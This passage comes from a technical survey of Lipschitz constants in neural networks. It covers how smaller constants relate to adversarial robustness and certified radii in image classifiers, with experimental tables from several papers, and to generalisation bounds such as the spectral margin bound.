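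The network with a constant of 1.32 also differed from the undefended one in using adversarial training and a final layer that applies a tanh function, which flattens large scores. Finlay and colleagues also trained the network with every combination of the three changes. The attack in the table is projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps along the gradient while staying within a fixed distance of the original image. Accuracy is in per cent, and the last column gives the median distance at which the attack succeeded.

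| Changes to training | Estimated constant | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy at distance 0.1 | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.70 | 95.9 | 46.0 | 0.09 |
| Slope penalty | 3.22 | 95.7 | 80.9 | 0.21 |
| Tanh layer | 5.87 | 96.0 | 76.0 | 0.34 |
| Slope penalty, tanh layer | 0.96 | 95.8 | 80.4 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial training | 5.22 | 96.4 | 86.5 | 0.30 |
| Adversarial training, slope penalty | 2.14 | 95.9 | 87.5 | 0.31 |
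| Adversarial training, tanh layer | 2.40 | 96.2 | 87.3 | 0.61 |
| All three | 1.32 | 95.9 | 87.9 | 0.56 |

The row for the slope penalty alone is the clearest evidence from this period that penalising steepness improves robustness. With the same architecture and almost the same accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy at distance 0.1 rose from 46% to 81%. The penalty also raised accuracy under attack for two other networks on CIFAR-10, from 44% to 73% for ResNet-34 and from 62% to 71% for the nine-layer AllCNN.

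Adding the penalty to adversarial training more than halved the network's estimated constant, from 5.22 to 2.14, but raised accuracy at distance 0.1 by only one point. The network with the lowest constant, 0.96, was less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained one with a constant of 5.22. A lower constant therefore didn't reliably mean a more robust network, even among networks with the same architecture and training data.

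The tanh layer shows one way this can happen. It applies the same increasing function to every normalised score, so the highest score stays the highest, but the slope is reduced wherever the scores are large. Adding such a function to a trained network would lower the constant and shrink the margin without moving any decision boundary. A network trained with the layer from the start can learn different boundaries, and the larger attack distances suggest that this one did.

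Flattened scores could also hide the gradients that the attack follows, as in Goodfellow's staircase example. Finlay and colleagues also ran the Boundary attack, which doesn't use gradients, and it was no stronger than projected gradient descent on any of their networks. This is some evidence that the gradients weren't hidden, though they ran the Boundary attack on only 1,000 images, for 5,000 steps each.

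At larger distances the slope penalty alone gave no protection. At 1.5, accuracy was zero with or without it. Finlay and colleagues report an error rate of 78.42% at that distance for a network with Lipschitz regularisation and the tanh layer but no adversarial training. This was 11 percentage points better than the best earlier result.

They also calculated how small the constant could be in principle. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are about 2.75 apart, so a function that scores the correct label 1 and all others 0 on every training image needs a constant of at least $1/2.75$, or 0.364. A theorem on extending Lipschitz functions shows that a function with this constant exists. Its certified radius would be at least 1.37 at every training image, while attacks on the undefended ResNeXt-34 succeeded at a median distance of 0.09. The training labels therefore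 don't require the network to be this fragile. The theorem doesn't show how accurate such a function would be on new images, or whether training could find it.

### Constants of ordinary networks

In all these experiments, training deliberately lowered a constant or the slopes that make it up. We can't tell from them whether, of two ordinary networks, the one with the smaller measured constant is more robust. Training that penalises steepness may also widen margins, smooth the network at typical images or change which features it uses, and any of these could make the network more robust.

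Finlay and colleagues measured three undefended architectures on two datasets, which gives a little evidence about ordinary networks. The distances are again the median distances at which projected gradient descent succeeded.

| Undefended network | CIFAR-10 constant | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-100 constant | CIFAR-100 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllCNN | 2.12 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.062 |
| ResNet-34 | 11.67 | 0.09 | 1.59 | 0.026 |
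| ResNeXt-34 | 13.70 | 0.09 | 1.89 | 0.047 |

On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AllCNN had the smallest Lipschitz constant and was the hardest to fool. On CIFAR-10, its constant was less than a fifth of ResNet-34's, but its attack distance was only about 1.4 times larger. On CIFAR-100, ResNeXt-34 had a larger constant than ResNet-34 but was considerably harder to fool.

Comparing the datasets gives the opposite pattern. Each architecture's constant was four to eight times smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, yet the attack needed at most about half the distance. A likely reason is that margins are smaller with 100 classes, but Finlay and colleagues don't report the margins. Three architectures are also too few to establish a correlation, and these differ in depth and design as well as in their constants.

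### How these defences compare with current ones

Attacks have become much stronger since 2017. The *RobustBench* leaderboard tests defences with AutoAttack, a set of attacks, some with full access to the network and others using only its outputs. When researchers applied AutoAttack to published defences, almost all were less robust than the original papers had reported. The accuracies of Parseval networks against a one-step attack are therefore best read as optimistic. In the SVHN comparison, their advantage had already disappeared under a stronger attack.

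A certified radius doesn't have this problem, because no future attack can succeed within it if the proof is correct. But the early certified radii were small. The main SVHN network with Lipschitz-margin training had a median radius of 0.029, about a fifth of the smallest distance used in current benchmarks for certified accuracy on CIFAR images (36/255, or about 0.141).

Researchers still use both early ideas in stricter forms. Many current methods make weights orthogonal by construction, rather than pulling them towards orthogonality with a penalty. One method learns an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and uses $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$ as the layer's weights. $W$ is orthogonal for every $\theta$, so the layer's constant is exactly 1 throughout training. Brau and colleagues trace a widely used training loss for such networks back to Lipschitz-margin training. With $L$ fixed at 1, the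 network can increase its certified radius only by widening its margins.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training by updating them only within the set of orthogonal matrices. It also replaces convolutions with an operation that shifts some of the features sideways by one position, which preserves all distances. On CIFAR-10, a network with 256 million weights classified 85.0% of test images correctly. It was correct with a certified radius of at least 0.141 for 73.2% of the images, and with a radius of at least 0.424 for 43.3%. A larger network, trained with additional synthetic images, reached 92.7%, 81.7% and 55.8% on the same three measures.

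These accuracies on unaltered images are still lower than the 96.28% of the Parseval network in 2017, which had no certificate. The gap is wider on ImageNet. The best LipNeXt model, with two billion weights, classified 57.0% of images correctly and certified 41.2% at a distance of 0.141. A version trained for a distance of 1 classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%, while the earlier Lipschitz network it was compared with certified 14.2%. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

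## Does a smaller constant make a network more robust?

A smaller Lipschitz constant makes a network more robust only if its margins don't shrink by as much. Suppose one network has a constant of 10 and classifies a photograph with a margin of 20, while another has a constant of 1 and a margin of 1. The certified radius from the previous section is the margin divided by $\sqrt2$ times the constant, which gives

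$$\frac{20}{\sqrt2\cdot 10}\approx 1.41 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt2\cdot 1}\approx 0.71.$$

The first network's constant is ten times larger, but its guaranteed distance is twice as long. Researchers still often infer from a smaller constant alone that a network is more robust. For example, *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) states as background that networks with smaller constants "are expected to be more robust".

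The ratio of margin to constant is also only a lower bound on the distance to a wrong answer. For example, two classifiers of a single number $x$ might each choose the class from the sign of a score. The first classifier's score is $x$, and the second's is $x$ clipped to the range $[-1, 1]$. Both scores have Lipschitz constant 1 and change sign at 0, so at $x=3$ the true distance is 3 for both classifiers. The ratio is 3 for the first classifier but only 1 for the second.

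For this reason, *LiST* (2026) recommends using certificates and attacks together. A network's robust accuracy at a given distance is at least the share of images it certifiably classifies correctly, and at most the share it still classifies correctly under attack, because the attack may have missed perturbations that cause errors.

When two networks are equally accurate, the one with the lower constant is often more robust. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two fully connected networks that both classify about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under a root-mean-square norm, the upper bound on the constant was 15.2 for one and 7,618.8 for the other. In attacks on 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound lost accuracy more gradually, and fooling it took larger changes to the images. But the networks also had different optimisers, so the constant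 may not explain the whole difference in robustness.

A lower constant might make individual networks more robust but an ensemble of them less robust. An ensemble combines the predictions of several networks, so an attacker gains most from a change to the input that fools them all. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) capped the spectral norms of layers in ResNet-18 classifiers and found that each classifier became more robust. It conjectures that lower constants also make the classifiers' decision boundaries more similar, so that an adversarial example made for one fools the others more often.

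### Accurate classifiers with small constants exist

A classifier can be both smooth and accurate only if images with different labels are far enough apart that its scores don't have to change steeply between them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart such images are using the $\infty$-norm, in which the distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value. The table gives the smallest distance between two training images with different labels, next to the size of change usually allowed in an attack.

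| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every dataset, the distance between classes is at least three times the attack size, and test images are about the same distance from training images of other classes. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet classes) leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

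Yang and colleagues then prove that this is enough for an accurate and robust classifier. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, let the score be the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by $r$:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal X_i)}{r},$$

and choose the class with the lowest score. An image of a cat has a cat score of 0, and all its other scores are at least 2. If the image moves by less than $r$, each score changes by less than 1, so the cat score stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. For CIFAR-10, $r$ could be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

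*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) had made a similar argument for several norms. In Euclidean distance, 95% of MNIST images are at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another class, and 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 away. A classifier could therefore be provably robust at half those distances. These radii are far larger than any method certified at the time, and larger than those in the LipNeXt results in the previous section.

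These proofs, like the theorem Finlay and colleagues used (discussed in the previous section), don't provide a useful classifier for new images. Computing the function in the theorem requires the distance to every possible picture of a cat. With only a training set, we can measure distances to the training images, but pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. Huster and colleagues say their own construction would probably generalise badly. Yang and colleagues also present proof-of-concept networks that are both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, but they leave open how to train such networks with existing methods.

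### What layer bounds prevent a network from expressing

In practice, researchers can't constrain the true constant directly, so they often constrain the product of the layers' constants. Huster and colleagues prove that this constraint limits which functions a ReLU network can compute. Their theorem uses the $\infty$-norm, for which a weight matrix's constant is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

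Consider the network's output as its input moves along a straight line. Add up all the changes in slope, and then add the absolute values of the slopes at the far left and far right. Huster and colleagues call this total the intrinsic variability of the slope. A straight line with slope $w$ has a total of $2|w|$. The function $|x|$ has a total of 4, because its slope changes by 2 at zero and has size 1 at both ends. The proof then follows the total through the network:

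1. If each input number changes at a rate of at most 1, its total is at most 2.
2. A weight matrix can multiply the largest total among the units by at most its $\infty$-norm.
3. A ReLU never increases a unit's total.

So if the layers' constants multiply to $k$, the output's total is at most $2k$. The function $|x|$ has a total of 4, so $k$ must be at least 2, although the function's true constant is 1. The gap grows with the number of corners. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine corners has a total of 20, so $k$ must be at least 10 for any ReLU network that computes it.

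They also extend this limit to Euclidean distance, arguing that a matrix's spectral norm is never larger than its $\infty$-norm. This is false in general, since the column $(1,1)^\top$ has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$ and an $\infty$-norm of 1. But a different argument shows that $|x|$ can't have a Euclidean layer bound of 1 either. If the spectral norms multiply to 1 and the output has slope 1 or −1 everywhere, no layer's ReLUs can shorten a change passing through it. A ReLU unit that is off removes its share of the change, so every unit that responds to the input would have to be on all the time, and the network would compute a straight line.

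This restriction doesn't by itself make a classifier less accurate. A ReLU network with a layer bound of 1 can compute $|x|/2$ instead of $|x|$. Halving every score leaves the predictions unchanged but halves the margins, and therefore the certified radii. For the zigzag, the certified radius would be a tenth of the one computed from the true constant.

Experiments on MNIST fit this account. Huster and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units and penalised the product of its two layers' constants. Strengthening the penalty at first increased the distance they could certify, but eventually it stopped helping and reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The same happened on the training images, so the network had trouble fitting the data, not just generalising from it. Adding layers helped little. Bounding the two layers jointly, as SeqLip does, gave better certificates, but this bound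 can also be arbitrarily loose for functions that oscillate.

### Networks built to have constant 1

Huster and colleagues called for networks that can represent any function with a given Lipschitz constant and have a tight bound. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) came close to this by replacing ReLU with an activation that sorts the units' values in small groups. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it never shortens a change in the way that a switched-off ReLU does. To compute $|x|$, multiply $x$ by the column $(1,-1)^\top/\sqrt2$, put the larger of the two results first, and multiply by the row $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$:

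$$x \;\mapsto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} x\\ -x\end{pmatrix} \;\mapsto\; \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} |x|\\ -|x|\end{pmatrix} \;\mapsto\; |x|.$$

Both matrices have spectral norm 1, so the layer bound is now 1, which is exact. Anil and colleagues also proved that sorting networks with weights constrained in a suitable norm can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region.

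Béthune and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, dispute the common belief that networks with constant 1 are inherently less accurate. If a classifier has constant $L$, dividing its scores by $L$ gives a classifier with constant 1 and the same predictions. Networks limited to constant 1 can therefore represent any decision boundary that a network with a finite constant can. They argue that the lower accuracy seen in practice depends largely on the loss function.

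A small example shows why the loss matters. Suppose the sign of a single score decides the class, the score has constant 1, and two training images with different labels are 0.2 apart. The scores can differ by at most 0.2, so the best balanced choice is 0.1 and −0.1. A common loss for a correct score $s$ is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\tau s}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. With $\tau=1$, the loss is 0.644 for each of the two images, compared with 0.693 if the network gives both a score of zero. Training has little to gain from separating the images and more to gain from widening the margins of easier ones. With $\tau=100$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.00005, so separating them matters a great deal. But a margin wider than 0.1 then brings almost no further benefit.

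Raising the temperature thus favours accuracy over wide margins, and lowering it does the reverse. Béthune and colleagues conclude that such loss settings control the balance between accuracy and robustness. *LiST* makes explicit that multiplying the score by $\tau$ before computing the loss has the same effect on training as allowing the network a Lipschitz constant of $\tau$. An ordinary network can reduce its loss by scaling up its scores, so it can separate close images without anyone choosing $\tau$.

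These results remove one theoretical obstacle, but the accuracy gap described in the previous section remains.

### Steep regions that no data reach

A global constant can be large because of inputs that never occur, as with $x^2$ in the first section, and this can make a certificate far too cautious. If a classifier with constant 1 is given a spike of slope 1,000 at a place 5 units from any real image, its global constant rises to about 1,000, and the certified radius of every image falls a thousandfold. But a change shorter than 5 can't move a real image to the spike, so the classifier resists such changes as well as before. A local constant around each image avoids this problem.

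Xu and Sivaranjani show how large the difference can be. For a random network with 30 layers, the product bound was about $3.1\times10^{10}$. Their algorithm, described earlier, certified bounds of 1.8 million for a ball of radius 5 around one input, 85,000 for radius 0.2 and 0.009 for radius 0.04. The slope at that input was 0.0015.

A local bound holds only inside its ball, which limits the radius it can certify. If the margin at that input were 1, the product bound would certify a distance of about $2\times10^{-11}$. With the local bound of 0.009, the formula gives 79, but the bound does not cover inputs more than 0.04 away, so the certified radius is 0.04. A larger ball allows a larger radius but usually has a larger constant, so one can try several balls and keep the largest certified radius.

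Xu and Sivaranjani also compared local bounds with attacks on two MNIST networks. Both had three hidden layers of 128 units and classified at least 98% of test images correctly. They trained one normally and the other with a penalty on the size of its Jacobian. They computed local bounds at 20 points and attacked the test images with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. The table gives the average local bound and the percentage of attacked images on which the network failed.

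| Radius | Bound, ordinary | Bound, penalised | Failures, ordinary | Failures, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65 | 4.25 |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 2.48 | 1.97 |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95 | 1.87 |

The penalised network had lower bounds and fewer failures at every radius, but the size of the difference in bounds doesn't predict the size of the difference in failures. At radius 1/256 the ordinary network's bound was 2.4 times as large, yet the failure rates were almost equal. They level off near 1.9%, which looks like the networks' error on unattacked test data, so attacks this small probably caused almost no failures. At radius 1/2 the bounds differed by only about 30%, but if we subtract the errors made without an attack, the attack caused about three times as many failures in the ordinary network.

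For the penalised network, the local bounds gave an average certified radius of 0.012 at the 20 points, six times the radius from the product bound. The attack results suggest that the true radius is still much larger, since the network withstood attacks at a distance of 0.5 on more than 95% of test images.

### Ranking networks by their local constants

Two networks can't show how reliably a constant predicts robustness. A better test would rank many networks by both measures. Yang and colleagues provide the data for a small version of this, with ten training settings on each of several datasets. For each test image, they used gradients to search nearby inputs for the largest ratio

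$$\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|_1}{\|x-x'\|_\infty}$$

and then averaged these maxima over the images. The result is an average of lower estimates of local constants.

They compared ordinary training with five kinds of robust training. Gradient regularisation penalises steep slopes, and local linear regularisation penalises curvature near the training images. The other three methods use adversarial examples. They are adversarial training; robust self-training, which combines adversarial training with the ordinary loss; and TRADES, which penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and for an altered copy. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with accuracies in per cent. The numbers in brackets are the weights on the robust part of the loss, and a gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy.

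| Training | Local constant | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap | Gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 80.7 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| Local linear regularisation | 94.7 | 91.4 | 22.1 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Robust self-training (0.5) | 20.7 | 85.1 | 39.6 | 14.8 | 36.3 |
| Robust self-training (1) | 23.2 | 84.6 | 40.9 | 15.3 | 41.3 |
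| Robust self-training (2) | 23.8 | 83.9 | 41.8 | 15.9 | 43.5 |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5 | 43.5 | 16.3 | 49.9 |
| TRADES (1) | 28.0 | 85.0 | 43.7 | 14.8 | 44.6 |
| TRADES (3) | 22.4 | 85.6 | 46.6 | 14.2 | 47.7 |
| TRADES (6) | 13.1 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 14.5 | 42.7 |

The overall pattern supports the usual view. The ordinary network was by far the steepest and failed on every attacked image, while TRADES with the highest weight gave the smoothest and most robust network. The rank correlation between smoothness and robustness is 1 if the order from smallest to largest constant matches the order from most to least robust. It is 0.68 for the ten CIFAR-10 networks, 0.76 for Restricted ImageNet, and 0.50 and 0.96 for a smaller and a larger network on MNIST.

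Most of the agreement on CIFAR-10 comes from the three least robust networks. Among the seven trained on adversarial examples, the rank correlation is only 0.11. In robust self-training, a higher weight on the robust part raised both the constant and the accuracy under attack. Gradient regularisation and TRADES with weight 1 had almost the same constant (28.5 and 28.0), but TRADES was twice as accurate under attack. Since Yang and colleagues don't report margins, we can't check whether margins explain this.

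A network can also be too smooth. For the smaller MNIST network, TRADES with weight 6 gave the lowest constant of the ten, 2.9, but only 93.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 8.8 and 97.2% for adversarial training. The TRADES network was also less accurate on unaltered digits, at 97.5% compared with 99.3%.

These correlations also call for caution because both the constants and the attacks come from ten steps of gradient search. If a network's gradients were masked, as in Goodfellow's staircase example, both searches could fail and the network would wrongly appear smooth and robust. Yang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a different attack, but it also relies on gradients.

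Much of the remaining weakness is a failure to generalise from training images to test images. The adversarially trained network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Yang and colleagues tried to narrow such gaps with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. For TRADES with weight 6, dropout cut the gap under attack from 42.7 to 26.5 percentage points, raised accuracy under attack to 52.3% and lowered the local constant from 13.1 to 8.1. With adversarial training, however, dropout raised the constant from 26.2 to 31.6 and left accuracy under attack nearly unchanged.

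### A Lipschitz penalty on the representation

One can also limit the Lipschitz constant of the encoder alone, rather than the whole network, and add a head with wide margins. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) does this with a head that stores one typical example, or prototype, for each class. The head compares an input's representation with those of the prototypes and assigns the input to the class of the nearest one.

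With this head, if the nearest prototype of the correct class is at distance 3 from the representation and the nearest wrong one is at distance 5, the representation can move by up to half the difference, or 1, before the prediction can change. If the encoder's local constant is 2, the input can move by up to 0.5. In general, if the head tolerates changes of size $\epsilon$ and the encoder has constant $L$, the input can move by up to $\epsilon/L$ before the prediction can change.

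A smaller $L$ doesn't automatically increase this distance. Khan and colleagues note that shrinking the representations shrinks both the tolerance and $L$, so the distance increases only if the tolerance becomes larger relative to $L$.

During training, they add random noise to each image and penalise the encoder if the representation moves by more than $L = 0.032$ times the length of the noise. They then freeze the encoder and compare three heads: an ordinary linear layer, a support vector machine (a linear classifier trained to have wide margins) and the prototypes. The table gives the average Euclidean distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack had to move an image to fool the prototype classifier. Imagenette is a set of photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

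| Dataset | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.57 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 0.387 | 0.414 |

On MNIST the penalty nearly doubled the distance, and it did the same for the other two heads. When each pixel could change by up to 0.2, the prototype classifier with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy against projected gradient descent, while the accuracy of every network without the penalty fell to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10 the penalty made no difference to the distance, and on Imagenette the improvement was within one standard deviation. The penalty also reduced the linear classifier's accuracy on unaltered images by 2.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on Imagenette.

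One possible reason is that the CIFAR-10 encoder never met the target. Its representations moved too far for 95% of the noisy images, compared with 25% on MNIST. Making the penalty ten times stronger cut the CIFAR-10 figure to 40%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 75.5% to 67.0%. The chosen target may also have done little more than shrink the representations. Setting $L$ to zero, which penalises any movement, gave almost the same training curves as setting it to 0.032.

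Khan and colleagues conclude that the choice of head mattered more than the Lipschitz penalty. On both sets of photographs, the attack needed clearly larger changes to fool the prototype classifiers than the others, with or without the penalty. They describe all their robustness results as empirical, because random noise can't establish an encoder's constant. They also report that in early experiments the attack was mistakenly set to increase the Lipschitz penalty as well as the classification loss, which weakened the attack and made the network look much more robust than it was.

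### A curve instead of a single number

Another response is to replace the constant with a measure that depends on distance. Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, propose the modulus of continuity, which for each distance $t$ gives the largest output change between any two inputs at most $t$ apart:

$$\omega(t) = \sup_{\|x-y\|\le t}\|f(x)-f(y)\|.$$

The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of $\omega(t)/t$, so it can be computed from the modulus of continuity $\omega$, which also gives the largest output change at each input distance $t$. The function $\tanh(x)$ has constant 1, which would allow its output to change by 200 between −100 and 100, but it changes by less than 2. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 has modulus $\sqrt t$, although it has no finite constant because it is infinitely steep at zero.

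Using the modulus of continuity instead of the Lipschitz constant can greatly increase the certified radius. The proof still holds if we replace $L\|\delta\|$ with $\omega(\|\delta\|)$, so a prediction with margin $m$ is safe at every distance $t$ for which $\sqrt2\,\omega(t) < m$. Suppose a network's outputs change at a rate of at most 1, except on a single narrow ramp where they change by 0.1 at a slope of 1,000. With a margin of 2, the Lipschitz constant certifies a distance of about 0.0014, while the modulus, which is at most $t+0.1$, certifies a distance of about 1.31.

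We rarely know the modulus of a real network, so Dölz and colleagues estimate it from samples. Their discrete modulus of continuity is the largest output change among sampled pairs at most $t$ apart. Computing it requires only inputs and outputs, so it works for any architecture, and a version that compares pairs within small batches is fast enough for ImageNet. But a sampled maximum can be too low, so the result isn't a certificate. They prove that the estimate approaches the true curve as the samples cover the input space more densely, but images have too many dimensions to cover densely, since even a grid with two values for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has about $10^{236}$ points.

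The same calculation on the correct answers in the data shows how much those answers vary at each distance, giving a curve against which a network can be compared. In tests on California house prices, the estimate for a linear network implied a Lipschitz constant of 1.11, close to the exact value of 1.12. For four larger networks, the sampled estimate was above the result from ECLipsE, an earlier algorithm by Xu and Sivaranjani that is supposed to give an upper bound. A correct lower estimate can't exceed a correct upper bound, so at least one of the two calculations must contain an error.

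A well-fitted network's curve followed the house-price curve at larger distances, while an overfitted network's curve rose above it. A third network, with 20 layers, underfitted and predicted nearly the same price for every house. It would have the smallest Lipschitz constant of the three, and its predictions would be the hardest to change, but they would be too inaccurate to help a buyer.

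## Does a smaller constant go with better generalisation?

Among networks trained on the same images, those with a smaller average slope near the data usually make fewer errors on new images. The correlation is much less clear for the Lipschitz constant, which depends on the largest slope. Nor does the correlation show that lowering the constant improves a network.

"Generalisation" can refer to the generalisation gap or to the test error. The gap is the error on new data minus the error on the training data. Most of the theory is about the gap, but users care about the test error. A smaller Lipschitz constant can narrow the gap and still make the classifier worse. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has a Lipschitz constant of 0, and its gap is also 0 because it is wrong 90% of the time on both the training and test sets.

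### How well smooth functions can fit noise

A model generalises badly when it memorises accidents of its training data. We can therefore bound the gap for a whole set of functions by asking how well the best of them could fit pure noise. Take inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and toss a fair coin for each, writing $\varepsilon_i = 1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. The Rademacher complexity of a set $H$ of functions is

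$$\mathfrak{R}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\sup_{h \in H} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i\, h(x_i)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon$ is the average over all the coin tosses. If the functions have values between −1 and 1, a complexity of 1 means that some function in the set matches any sequence of tosses exactly. A complexity near 0 means that even the best function barely beats guessing. By a standard theorem, the average loss on new data is, with high probability, at most the average training loss plus twice the complexity of the losses, plus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. This holds for every function in the set at once, so it also holds for whichever one training selects.

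Linear functions show how the slope comes in. Let $H$ contain every function $h(x) = w \cdot x$ with $\|w\| \le L$, so that each has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$. For given tosses, the best $w$ points in the direction of $\sum_i \varepsilon_i x_i$, which gives

$$\mathfrak{R}(H) = \frac{L}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big\|\sum_i \varepsilon_i x_i\Big\| \le \frac{L}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \|x_i\|^2}.$$

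The inequality holds because the products $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ of different tosses average to zero. If every input has length $B$, the right-hand side is $LB/\sqrt n$. Halving the Lipschitz constant halves the complexity, and so does using four times as much data.

A limit on the Lipschitz constant achieves much less for functions in general. Suppose all the training images are at least 1 apart. Any labelling with 1 and −1 then changes by at most 2 over a distance of at least 1, so some function with constant 2 fits it exactly, by the extension theorem mentioned earlier. The set of all functions with constant 2 therefore has the highest possible complexity. The distances between CIFAR-10 classes given earlier suggest that real images may well be far enough apart for this to matter. A useful bound for neural networks has to account for their weights as well as their smoothness.

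### The spectral margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved the best-known bound of this kind. Take a network with $D$ layers and weight matrices $A_1, \dots, A_D$, and $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every such network and every margin $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \widehat{\mathcal R}_\gamma + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|\,R_A}{\gamma\, n}\ln W + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

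$$R_A = \left(\prod_{i=1}^D \rho_i\|A_i\|_2\right)\left(\sum_{i=1}^D \left(\frac{\|A_i^\top - M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\widehat{\mathcal R}_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ raises this term and lowers the next one.
- $\|X\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. If every input has length $B$, it is $B\sqrt n$, so the main term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.
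- $\rho_i$ is the Lipschitz constant of layer $i$'s activation function, which is 1 for ReLU. The first bracket is therefore the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.
- $M_i$ is a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as zero for AlexNet or the identity for a residual network. The norm $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ adds up the lengths of the rows of $A_i - M_i$, so the second bracket measures how far the weights are from the reference.
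- $W$ is the largest number of units in any layer, counting the input, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors.

The bound depends on the margin because the proof replaces the count of errors with a loss that falls linearly from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at margin $\gamma$. This slope of $1/\gamma$ multiplies differences between scores. The product of spectral norms appears because the proof approximates each weight matrix by the nearest one on a finite list, and later layers can multiply the error in layer $i$ by as much as the product of their spectral norms. The number of networks the lists can produce then gives an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity.

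Both parts of the ratio are necessary. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound that used the margin without the norms would not be valid, because rescaling the weights can enlarge every margin without changing a prediction. Such rescaling changes neither the ratio nor the certified radius.

### How loose the bound is

Even for a very smooth network, the bound can be useless as a number. Take ten layers, each with an orthogonal matrix of 1,000 rows, and set the reference matrices to zero. All spectral norms are 1, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Each matrix has 1,000 rows of length 1, so the second bracket is $(10 \times 1{,}000^{2/3})^{3/2}$, or about 31,600. The network sends zero to zero, so an input of length $B$ can't have a margin above $\sqrt2 B$. With 50,000 training images of that length, the main term is at least

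$$\frac{31{,}600}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt{50{,}000}} \approx 100,$$

before the hidden factors. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound tells us nothing. It would take about 500 million images to bring this term down to 1.

For ordinary networks, the product of the spectral norms adds to the problem, since it can be many orders of magnitude above any slope on real data, as described earlier. A better proof can't remove this problem, because Bartlett and colleagues show that the Rademacher complexity of all ReLU networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most $r$ grows at least in proportion to $r$. The set includes networks that have slope $r$. If a network's norms multiply to a million but its steepest slope is 10, a bound based only on the norms must still cover networks with a slope of a million.

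Bartlett and colleagues tested their bound by checking whether it ranked networks correctly, which a bound can do even when it is far too large. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms correlated with the generalisation gap across the two tasks, but it kept growing during training after the gap had levelled off. Dividing the product by the margin removed this growth. The ratio also ranked datasets sensibly by difficulty, with MNIST easiest, then CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100, which was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

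This evidence is encouraging but limited. Random labels change the task itself, and a measure that separates such extreme cases may not predict which of two networks trained on the same correct labels will generalise better.

### Average slopes near the data

In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), Novak, Bahri and colleagues made that comparison for thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets. The networks had up to 65 layers and 65,536 units per layer, and differed in activation function, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Their main comparisons included only networks with perfect or nearly perfect training accuracy, so the generalisation gap was practically the same as the test error.

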